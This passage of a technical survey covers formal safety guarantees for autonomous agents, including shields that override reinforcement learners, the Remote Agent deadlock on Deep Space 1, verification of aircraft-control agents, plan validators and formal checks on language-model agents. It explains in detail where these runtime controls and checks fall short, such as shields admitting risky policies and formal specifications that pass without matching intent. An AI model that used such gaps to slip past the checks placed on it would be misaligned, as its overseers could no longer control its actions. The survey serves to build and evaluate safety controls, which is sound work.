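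The deployments are good evidence that the method is practical, but much weaker evidence that its probabilities are right. Lacerda and colleagues give the size of the delivery model and the planning time, but do not compare the predicted rate of successful deliveries with the actual one. If a planner predicts a 0.9 probability of success for each of a large set of deliveries, about nine in ten should succeed, and months of logs would be enough to check this.

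The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission planning for mobile robots with probabilistic guarantees* describes the group's later work on adding underwater currents and radiation to the models, and on guarantees for teams of tens of robots.

### When the agent issues the wrong action

So far, all the uncertainty has been in the agent's environment. In *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that sometimes issues an action it didn't intend. The term "trembling hand" comes from game theory. For each state s and intended action a, the designer supplies a probability distribution err(s, a) over the actions the agent may actually issue.

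If each issued action has only one outcome, these errors are the only source of chance, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of all the actions that lead there. The same idea works when the outcomes have probabilities too. If the robot at the depot means to try the door but takes the lift by mistake one time in ten, its best chance of reaching the ward satisfies

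V = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2V) + 0.1 × 0.95

which gives about 0.994. Without the errors it was 1, and no amount of patience can recover the difference.

The more interesting case combines errors of known frequency with an environment of unknown behaviour. Suppose the hospital has a ramp that always works, but it has no idea how often the lift jams. The robot means to take the ramp and takes the lift by mistake one time in ten. Since nobody can put a number on the lift, Yu and colleagues assume the worst outcome whenever the environment has a choice, and average only over the agent's errors:

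V(s) = maxₐ Σ err(s, a)(a′) × min V(s′)

The sum is over the actions a′ that the agent may issue, and the minimum is over the possible outcomes s′ of each action. For the ramp, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The hospital gets a guarantee of 0.9 without guessing anything about the lift.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person moves some of them. The robot may pick up the wrong block or put one in the wrong place. The person has a limited number of moves, since otherwise the robot could guarantee nothing. With five blocks and three human moves, the model had 1,724 states and a laptop found the strategy in 46 seconds. With eight human moves, it had 3,879 states and took 347 seconds, so the time grew much faster than the number of states. The guarantee also relies on knowing how often the robot makes these mistakes, which somebody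 would have to measure for a real robot.

### Putting a shield around a learner

Many agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Such a policy comes with no proof about how it will behave, and it changes as learning continues. A shield restricts the policy with a computed filter, which lets the agent choose freely among the actions that keep it inside a safe region.

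Suppose the hospital's lift stands in a lobby whose door locks behind the robot, so that the robot can leave only by taking the lift. From the depot the robot can enter the lobby or try the corridor door, and the bad state is "stuck". The shield comes from a game in which the agent tries to avoid the bad state forever and the environment tries to force it there:

1. Start with every state that isn't bad: depot, lobby, corridor and ward.
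2. Remove each state in which every action has some outcome outside the set. The lobby goes, because its only action may leave the robot stuck.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The depot stays, because trying the door leads only to the depot or the corridor. What remains is the winning region W.
4. For each state in W, allow exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in W. At the depot, this permits the door and forbids the lobby.
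5. While the robot runs, carry out the learner's choice if it is allowed, and otherwise replace it with an allowed action.

The shield forbids entering the lobby even though doing so causes no immediate harm. A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the robot in, and it would then be too late to prevent harm.

The robot stays safe because it starts in W, every allowed action keeps it in W whatever the outcome, and W contains no bad state. Each state in W also has at least one allowed action, so the shield never blocks every action. This proof doesn't depend on the learner, so it holds for a policy that is untrained, badly trained or still changing. Like the earlier guarantees, it depends on the model being right.

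A shield of this sort also has no interest in the task, so it is up to the rewards to get the robot moving.

Shields began with safety games in 2015, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), and in 2018 Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning. Their shield makes every agent safe and never overrules an agent that was already safe. Later researchers have worked on making shields easier to compute and use. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, split the model into parts and compute a shield for each in parallel, for agents that can't see the full state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes slow adoption mainly to missing software, and connects a shield-synthesis tool called Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents.

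### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could eventually make harm unavoidable, however unlikely the harm is. On a robot whose wheels may slip, that can rule out almost every action. A shield can instead allow actions that add only a little risk compared with the safest one available, but these small risks add up. No single ride looks dangerous if a lift jams once in a hundred rides, yet a robot that takes ten such rides has a nearly 10% chance of getting stuck.

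*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. To see why, suppose a hospital tosses a coin each morning to send its robot to the north or the south wing. Each wing has a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash, and the hospital accepts a crash probability of up to 0.5. A robot that takes the bad route in only one wing stays within the limit, whichever wing that is. A shield that never overrules an acceptable robot must therefore allow the bad route in both wings, so it also allows a robot that takes the bad route in both and crashes every day. A limit of 0.5 is unrealistically high, but the same result holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

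The limit covers everything the robot might do, but the shield observes only what happens today. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in the other wing, and in this example it allows the daily crashes. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other wing and allows neither bad route. Heck and colleagues prefer what they call a saturated shield, which might allow the bad route in the north wing and forbid it in the south. The choice of wing is arbitrary, but the shield keeps to the limit and couldn't allow any further policy without breaking it.

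They build such a shield gradually. It starts as a classical shield and records the choices it overrules. After each run, it begins to allow a recorded choice if the worst policy it would then permit still stays within the limit. It has to wait until the run is over. If it allowed choices during the run, it would permit the bad route in whichever wing the robot was in that day, and the robot would again crash every day.

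Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four small simulated environments. The table shows the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of harm. The simple shield allows any action that adds little risk, and the online shield is the gradual one.

| Environment | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by classical shield | Choices allowed by simple shield (risk) | Choices allowed by online shield (risk) |
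|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% (47.9%) | 87.0% (6.2%) |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) |

The classical shield reduced the risk to zero in all four environments, but in the slippery corridor it overrode 98% of the choices of an agent that was already within the risk limit. The simple shield exceeded the limit in two environments. The online shield stayed within it in all four and allowed far more of the agent's choices than the classical shield did.

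How much a shield interferes also depends on the agent. When Heck and colleagues trained a power-management agent to prefer safe choices, even the classical shield allowed 98% of its choices. It therefore seems better to train an agent to be cautious and then add a shield than to rely on the shield alone for safety.

Shielding required modest computing resources. Including simulation time, the online shield handled about 700 to 1,800 choices a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical one, and no shield used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The effect on the agent's performance is less clear, because the comparison measured how many choices were overruled, not how much reward was lost. An agent may lose little if the replacement choices are nearly as good, but it may fail its task entirely if the shield keeps blocking the only route to completing it. The risk limit also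 applies to each run separately, so with a 20% risk per run, harm is nearly certain over a few dozen runs.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

All these guarantees depend on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. If 95 of 100 recorded lift rides succeeded, the estimate is 0.95, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. For a door that opened on 80 of 100 tries, the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. A value such as 0.99 is more precise than the data support.

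Interval models accept this. They give each probability a range, and a robust strategy maximises the chance of success for the worst values within the ranges:

V(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′) V(s′)

The minimum is over all distributions p that the ranges for state s and action a allow. For the hospital robot, the worst case is a success rate of 0.89 for the lift and 0.71 for the door.

| Steps allowed | Best chance with the estimates | Best chance with the worst values |
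|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

The best first actions are the same, but a hospital that needs 0.99 should now allow three steps. The two 95% intervals can also be wrong. We can be at least 90% confident that both are right, so we can claim only that much confidence in the new guarantee.

The intervals widen quickly when data are scarce. A robot that keeps separate figures for each hour, as in the office deployments, has fewer observations for each. Ten rides at 9 a.m. without a jam show only that the lift's success rate at that hour is probably above 0.69. Robust planning can also take longer, because the program must solve a small minimisation problem for every state and action in every round. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it avoids this by taking the worst outcome in each set as the worst case.

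Classical shields are less affected by bad estimates because they depend only on which outcomes are possible. But a rare outcome may be missing from the data. A lift that has run 100 times without jamming may still jam on up to about 3% of rides, and a shield based only on those rides would let the robot use it freely. Heck and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the MDP is fully known. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes a shield from samples, using one set of data to enlarge the safe region and another to certify it. If it used the same data for both, states that looked safe only by chance in that data would also pass certification.

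Better estimates don't help if the structure of the model is wrong. Suppose the hospital's door is locked on one day in five and opens at the first try on all other days. Records of first tries would still show an 80% success rate, but retrying is now useless. The best strategy is to try once and then take the lift, which succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 however much time the robot has. The original MDP gave a success probability of 1, and its policy would keep the robot retrying a locked door all day. Replacing 0.8 with an interval doesn't fix this, because the model still treats each try as independent of the last.

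Lacerda and colleagues include each door's status in the model's states, as unchecked, open or closed. Once the robot finds a door closed, it plans around it for the rest of the task. They acknowledge that people open and close doors in the meantime, and offer a version in which the robot rechecks an open door before using it again. That version still treats a closed door as closed until the task ends.

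## How is the agent's own decision-making software checked?

The guarantees described so far don't cover mistakes in the program that controls the agent. The best-documented case of such a mistake is in Remote Agent, software that NASA put in control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Researchers had found a timing error in one part of the software in 1997, and an error of the same type in another part blocked the program during the flight.

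### Remote Agent

Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, which they have already checked against every known constraint. They sent Remote Agent goals instead, and it worked out the commands on board. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its main parts:

- The planner turned the goals into a plan, a set of activities with flexible times.
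- The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands and monitoring the results.
- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, worked out the state of the spacecraft from a model, detected faults and suggested repairs.

The executive ran many tasks at once, which made it hard to test. Pecheur explains in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* that the steps of such tasks may run in a different order each time, so the same test can give different results.

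### The 1997 analysis

In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed part of its executive with the model checker SPIN (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). The team chose the code that prevents conflicts between tasks, such as one task turning a camera on while another turns it off. Before a task brings about a property such as "camera on", it must lock that property in a table. The property may still fail later, so a background program called a daemon compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's current state. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes.

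This code was about 3,000 lines of Lisp. The team rewrote it by hand as a 500-line model in PROMELA, SPIN's input language, leaving out whatever didn't affect the table and allowing only a few tasks and properties. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one more week. The team checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property fails, the tasks that depend on it must eventually stop:

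□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed)

SPIN explored up to 200,000 states for each version of the model, in 20 seconds or less. The team found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. One of the three was in the daemon:

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no conflict.
2. It checks a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
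3. Before it falls asleep, a property fails and a signal announces the change.
4. The daemon falls asleep. It has missed the signal, so it doesn't discover the failure.

The error appears only if the signal arrives in the short gap between the decision and the sleep. A test may never produce that timing, but SPIN tries every order in which the tasks can take turns. The team suggested putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks can't interrupt. Remote Agent's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have revealed the errors.

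### The deadlock in flight

Testing was nonetheless the main preparation for the flight. Nayak and colleagues, who built Remote Agent, could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems, so they ran most of their tests on simpler simulators. They report finding and fixing more than 800 bugs in six months. (Havelund and colleagues give a much lower figure, 100 to 200 in 18 months.)

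Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the ground team noticed that the software had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger. Two tasks in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was again a missing critical section, which left a gap between checking for new events and going to sleep.

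The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing. McHale, a trade journalist, quotes a team member as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The engineers found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. Mission managers decided not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. On Friday, Remote Agent ran for another six hours without the correction and completed its remaining objectives.

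Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their methods could have caught the error. They received the executive's source code on a Friday, without being told where the fault was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled these in Java and used a new tool, Java PathFinder, to translate the model for SPIN. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the deadlock.

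The experiment wasn't entirely blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both groups noticed that the code resembled the error from 1997. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that one would have found the deadlock in a large program that nobody suspected.

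The 1997 analysis couldn't have prevented the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. The team was evaluating model checking and had neither the task nor the resources to model the whole executive. Even for the part it modeled, the team did not prove the code correct. It had simplified the code informally, so the model may have lacked some of the program's errors, although every error the team found in the model was also in the Lisp code. The flight error followed a known pattern, and people found it by reading the code. Searching all new code for that pattern would have been easier than modeling the whole executive and would have had a fair chance of catching the error.

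### Programs made of beliefs and plans

Translating a program into a model by hand is slow, and the model may differ from the program. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues avoid the translation by writing the agent's decision-making part in a language designed for verification and checking the program itself. Their 2013 paper, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, uses belief-desire-intention agents. An agent's beliefs are its stored information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These words are metaphors. An agent "believes" that its fuel is low if that statement is in its database or follows from what is there.

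Their language, Gwendolen, consists mainly of plans with three parts: an event, a guard and a list of deeds. This one comes from a program that flies a simulated aircraft:

`+!missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), ¬B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect)`

The event is the arrival of a new goal, to complete the mission. The guard, in braces, holds if the agent believes that its phase of flight is unknown and does not believe that it has a working connection to its environment. If the event occurs and the guard holds, the agent sends a message asking to connect.

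The model checker for such programs is AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder. It builds on a later version of Java PathFinder that runs Java programs directly, without translating them for SPIN. Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, explain how it explores every run:

1. It runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that records each point where more than one thing could happen next.
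2. Alongside the run, an automaton watches for behaviour that violates the property.
3. If the automaton finds a violation, AJPF stops and prints the run as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise it goes back to an earlier choice and follows an alternative. When no alternatives are left, the property holds for every run.

Most of the choices come from the agent's inputs. If a sensor may or may not report something, AJPF explores both cases. The number of runs grows quickly, since five independent yes-or-no reports arriving together give 32 cases. However, nobody has to model the physical world that produces the reports.

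Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give an example from a robot that searches collapsed buildings:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must also believe either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. A proof of this property doesn't show that the area is really empty, because the sensors may miss someone under the rubble. Besides the operator for belief, the property language has similar operators for the agent's goals, intentions and actions, and for what it can perceive.

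### An aircraft that follows the Rules of the Air

The most detailed application is to unmanned aircraft. Human pilots in Britain must obey the Rules of the Air, so a program that replaces the pilot should obey them too. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, starts with three of these rules. An aircraft must turn right if it meets another head-on, make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome.

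Their Gwendolen agent had 44 plans and gave collision avoidance priority over navigation. When the researchers deliberately removed this priority, the aircraft started turning right to avoid another aircraft, then turned left to follow its route. AJPF detected this fault. It took minutes or hours to check one rule, while SPIN took milliseconds with a simpler PROMELA model of the aircraft.

The team then improved the agent so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft seemed about to turn left, as a sensible pilot would. This broke the written rule, so they also had to change the formal property. The Rules of the Air leave such exceptions to a pilot's judgement, but a formal specification has to state them.

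A later study, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, covered 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good piloting. One formula served for three different rules about avoiding collisions:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

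The formula requires that if the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula doesn't specify a right turn or a deadline. It adequately represents the rules only if, as the researchers assume, the sensors report every intruder and the route planner and flight controls then steer around it.

AJPF also found an error that nobody had planted. The agent should eventually delete every fuel reading it receives, so that it never holds an old figure alongside a new one. It received readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. With two figures in its database, it might have approved a route for which the aircraft didn't have enough fuel. The error hadn't shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. AJPF found it in 5 minutes and 41 seconds, after exploring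 28 states. Checking the corrected program took nearly two hours and covered 365 states, because AJPF could no longer stop at the first violation.

The rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others needed a different approach, because it involves distances. Webster and colleagues built a simple physical model of one head-on encounter and varied the range of the aircraft's detector from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of a metre. AJPF confirmed that the agent never believed the separation to be unsafe. With the detector at full range, the two aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in this model but only 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator. Much of the difference arose because the model's aircraft turned instantaneously. With gradual turns, the modelled separation fell to 929 feet, and the property still held. The original error did not matter for the 500-foot rule, because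 820 feet is well above the limit. But with the detector at full range, a 1,000-foot rule would have passed the check and failed in the simulator.

### Choices and effects

Dennis and colleagues argue that it is most important to verify that such a system never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They replace the usual safety requirement, □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), with □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening). They then prove properties of the agent's choices given its beliefs, and leave the effects of those choices to other methods.

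One reason to check the agent's choices rather than their effects is that a guarantee about effects depends on assumptions about the world that may be hidden deep in the model. A guarantee about choices can cover every combination of inputs without assuming what causes them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep it safe. When a program makes the decisions, regulators can check whether it will. Checking choices also separates accidental from deliberate danger, which matters to the public and to accident investigators.

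An agent with good intentions can still do harm if its beliefs are false. Suppose a detector misses one approaching aircraft in twenty. In those encounters the agent never believes there is an intruder, so the collision-avoidance property holds even if the two aircraft collide. The 500-foot property has a similar weakness, because it requires only that the agent never believe the separation is unsafe. An agent whose detector has failed meets this requirement because it has no beliefs about separation. Requiring the agent always to believe that the separation is safe would be stricter, since an agent without information would fail.

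Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that their proofs are only half of the analysis. The other half is establishing how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, which may need quite different techniques. They connect the two by writing facts about the surroundings as explicit assumptions. For a satellite, they assume that whenever it plans a route back to its path, it eventually believes it has arrived, and that its maintenance procedure then keeps it believing so. From these assumptions they prove that the satellite will eventually believe it is on the path and keep believing it. If its thrusters may break beyond repair, they can still prove that it will eventually either hold that belief permanently or have told ground control about a problem. Some proof attempts failed and revealed bugs. One bug could make the satellite try to move to two places at once if a new order arrived during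 a repair.

This division of work seems sensible, as long as nobody assumes the first half is enough. The second half is probably much harder for a machine that interprets camera images or sonar. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, either. The outdated fuel reading was a false belief, but AJPF could catch it because it came from the agent's own program and not from a sensor.

### Moving the hard part into the planner

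Michael Fisher wants the agent to be as small as possible, because verification takes so much computation that checking very large agents is probably infeasible (interview with Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*). In his designs, separate modules make the plans and the agent only chooses among them. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Veres, 2016) proposes a simplified agent system called LISA, which also relies more on external planners. LISA uses a probabilistic model checker to verify the agent's plans while the agent runs, because checking everything at design time was too complex.

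Both designs make the agent easier to check by moving more of the deliberation into the planner. AJPF can prove that the agent picks the plan it believes to be safest, but this does not ensure that the plan is safe if the planner wrongly labels it as such.

Pecheur suggests checking the planner in two parts, a general reasoning engine and a model of the particular spacecraft. Experts could prove the engine correct once, and a model checker could then examine each new model. His group tried model checking on a small sample of the Remote Agent planner's model, leaving out the timing. The model checker SMV took about 0.05 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for the alternatives. But Pecheur warns that a system with a correct engine and a correct plan may still perform badly, for example by failing to recognise a fault.

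Proving the engine correct once is attractive if it is small and rarely changes. But fast modern planners are usually large, full of shortcuts, and frequently revised, and each revision could invalidate the proof.

### Checking each plan

Checking the planner's output is often easier. If every action has one outcome, a plan is a list of actions, and a validator can check it as follows:

1. Start with the facts that hold in the initial state.
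2. Check that these facts allow the next action.
3. Update the facts with the action's effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the plan, then check that the goal holds.

A planner may search through billions of states to find a list of 50 actions, but the validator follows only those 50 steps. The validator can be a short program, and it doesn't have to change when the planner does. It can also check plans from any other source, including a language model.

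The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. Organisers of the international planning competition have long used it to check competitors' plans. VAL also handles continuously changing quantities and actions that take time, so it is far more complicated than the four steps above and could contain errors.

In 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich built a plan validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can confirm every step. They defined the meaning of a fragment of PDDL, the standard input language for planners, and proved that the validator accepts a plan exactly when the plan is valid under that definition. The validator was fast enough for competition problems. The proof doesn't cover the parser, which reads the text of the problem, so a parsing mistake could still make the validator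 check the wrong problem. In 2022 Abdulaziz and Lukas Koller did the same for plans whose actions take time and may overlap.

Checking is harder when actions have several outcomes, because the validator must follow all of them. For the hospital robot's policy of trying the door and then driving, the validator finds three reachable states (depot, corridor and ward) and confirms that the robot can still reach the ward from each, so the plan is strong cyclic. Validating a policy is therefore a form of model checking. It doesn't require searching for a policy, but the time it takes grows with the number of states the policy can reach, which may be enormous. Synthesis tools can use the same safeguard by having a model checker check each finished strategy against the original formula.

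### Verified planners and proofs that no plan exists

A validator can't help when the planner reports that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check. If the report is wrong, a hospital could rebuild a corridor unnecessarily, or a spacecraft could abandon a goal it could have reached.

One remedy is to verify the planner, or at least its most important part. Abdulaziz and Friedrich Kurz did this for planners that translate the question of whether a plan exists within a given length into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver. They wrote the translation in Isabelle/HOL and proved it correct. The verified translation was practical for standard problems of reasonable size. They also used it to test a leading planner of the same kind, and found errors that a plan validator would never have revealed, in which the planner wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed.

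Maximilian Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified programs for solving Markov decision processes, including one for value iteration. In more recent work on larger models, they let an unverified program solve the linear programming problems and used verified software to check its solutions. They thus combined two approaches, proving the overall method correct and checking the results of the part that is hardest to verify.

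The other remedy is for the planner to produce evidence that no plan exists. In 2017 Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert showed how, in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*. Their basic certificate is a set of states that passes three tests:

- It contains the start state.
- It contains no goal state.
- No action leads out of it.

An agent that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal.

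Suppose a robot has to enter a locked ward, and the only key is inside. The certificate could be the set of states where this formula holds:

¬robot_in_ward ∧ key_in_ward ∧ ward_locked

The start state satisfies the formula and no goal state does. The robot can't pick up the key without being in the ward, can't unlock the ward without the key, and can't enter while the ward is locked. Its other actions don't affect any of the three facts. If the building also has 30 other doors, the set contains more than a billion states, but the checker only has to test the formula against each kind of action. This is quick if the planner writes the set in a suitable form, such as a binary decision diagram.

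Eriksson and colleagues showed that many kinds of planner could produce these certificates. They added certificate generation to an existing planner, wrote an independent checker, and found the extra computation tolerable. A year later they introduced a more flexible system, in which the planner writes a proof as a series of small steps.

In 2025 Simon Dold, Helmert and colleagues extended the idea to certificates that no plan costs less than a given amount, which can show that a plan has the lowest possible cost. David Wang and Abdulaziz extended it to problems with timed actions the same year. Their method translates a problem into automata with clocks, runs a model checker on them, and checks the model checker's answer. Both the translation and the final checker are verified.

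Most of this work assumes that each action has one outcome. For strong planning, the third test would require only that every action available in a state in the set has at least one outcome that is also in the set. When a fixpoint planner such as FONDANT finds no strong plan, the states outside its winning region already form such a set. A small independent program could check this set, so a designer wouldn't have to trust the planner's code.

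A planner can also fail by running out of time, which leaves no plan or certificate to check. Most of the faults that Nayak and colleagues found in Remote Agent's planner in 1999 were cases where it worked correctly but couldn't find a plan within its time limit. They redesigned the mission to avoid the difficult combinations of constraints, then identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two new bugs. The analysis also showed that the planner would still fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened in flight.

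## Can agents built on language models be given formal guarantees?

A plan validator can check a plan from any source, including a language model, but the validator needs a model of the actions and a precise goal. Agents built on language models usually have neither.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a task in ordinary language and a set of tools, such as "look up a reservation" or "issue a refund", and runs the tool calls the model writes. The proofs described so far connected a strategy, a specification and a domain model. In a language-model agent, the strategy is hidden in billions of numerical weights, and the same request may lead to different actions each time. The specification is a sentence like "cancel my flight and refund me", and there is usually no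 domain model, because nobody has written down what each tool can do in every state.

Formal guarantees are still possible, but they cover only the part of the system that somebody has made formal. Researchers have put that part in four places:

| Where the formal part sits | What it can guarantee | What still depends on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| A classical planner | The plan solves the problem as translated | Translating the task correctly |
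| A checker that tests a whole plan before execution | The plan meets the specification | Writing the plan and following it, and often writing the specification |
| A rule engine that tests each action | No executed action breaks the rules | Finishing the task |
| A model checker that treats the language model as a policy | How likely the policy is to fail in a given model | Choosing every action |

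### Translating the task for a classical planner

In the first design, the language model only translates the request into the planning language PDDL, and a classical planner produces the plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM+P, a 2023 system of this kind, as producing sound plans. These plans are sound for the translated problem, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

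Suppose a hospital tells its robot to enter the corridor only after the cleaners have left. A correct formula is (¬enter) W left. W means "weak until", which works like "until" except that the cleaners need never leave. A translator might instead write □(left → ◇enter). Any planner or model checker will accept this formula too, but it requires the robot to enter at some point after the cleaners have left, and doesn't stop it from entering while they are there.

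*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that translation into formal language is the main bottleneck. In several of the studies, language models wrote well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often failed to capture the intended meaning. For planning problems, the review relies on Planetarium, a benchmark that compares each generated PDDL problem with a correct one. Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its output had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

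These figures describe two models on one benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models would score.

Two later projects translated whole rulebooks with newer models. They measured how well the finished agents behaved, which doesn't give a comparable percentage, but both found that translation still needs checking. He and colleagues had a language model draft rules from the policy documents of three benchmarks, then went through the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing their results, they still had to correct some wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

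In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) automated the checking with Claude Opus 5. One agent translates a manual into formulas. Another invents example runs and labels each as allowed or forbidden by the manual. A program compares these labels with the formulas' results and returns any disagreements for revision. The finished agents complied less often when weaker models did the translation. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the examples doesn't prove the formulas correct. The two agents could, for instance, misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

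### Checking a whole plan before the agent acts

In the second design, the language model writes the plan and a formal tool checks it. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tried this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. Each problem described a goal, the available actions and a proposed plan in ordinary language. The language model turned the plan into a state-transition model and the goal into an LTL formula, and the model checker NuSMV tested whether the state-transition model satisfied the formula. For comparison, they also asked the language model directly whether each plan was valid.

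| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with model checker | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o with model checker | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |

F1 combines the share of plans judged valid that really were valid with the share of valid plans that the method recognised. Both scores leave out the cases where NuSMV gave no verdict because it couldn't process errors in the language model's output. If those count as failures, GPT-5 with the model checker judged about 89% of the plans correctly. Both language models did better without the checker.

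Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan's intent. The F1 score of 96.3% doesn't capture this, because it measures only whether the final yes-or-no answers were right. Since GPT-5 wrote both the model and the formula, a single misunderstanding could affect both and go unnoticed.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, reduce that risk by separating the two jobs. Their system plans missions for farm robots from requests in ordinary language:

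1. One agent writes the mission. A second agent, which doesn't see the mission, writes an LTL formula for the same request. Both use Claude Sonnet 4.
2. The software library Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula.
3. GPT-5 judges whether these runs match the request. If they don't, the second agent rewrites the formula.
4. The model checker SPIN tests the mission against the formula. If the mission fails, the first agent rewrites it.

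Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested the system on 14 missions, five times each. It succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts, and 11 missions succeeded every time. Vague wording caused most of the failures. One mission with nested conditions succeeded on all five tries when the request was explicit, but on only two of five when the researchers worded it more qualitatively. The system detected 16 conflicts between the request, the formula and the mission, and resolved 10 of them.

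SPIN's proof is exhaustive, but it shows only that the mission satisfies the formula. GPT-5 judges whether the formula matches the farmer's request by looking at a few example runs. Some requests were impossible. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, and nothing in the system caught the mistake, although the planner had the field's dimensions. What appears to be the same mission is listed as a success on all five tries. Zuzuárregui and Carpin recommend adding constraints that apply to every mission, such as staying inside the field.

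Checking in advance is easier when designers have fixed the agent's workflow. AgentProof, by Dantas and colleagues, extracts the workflow graph from the agent's code and checks it against temporal rules. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. But most deployed agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one, so they have no complete graph to check.

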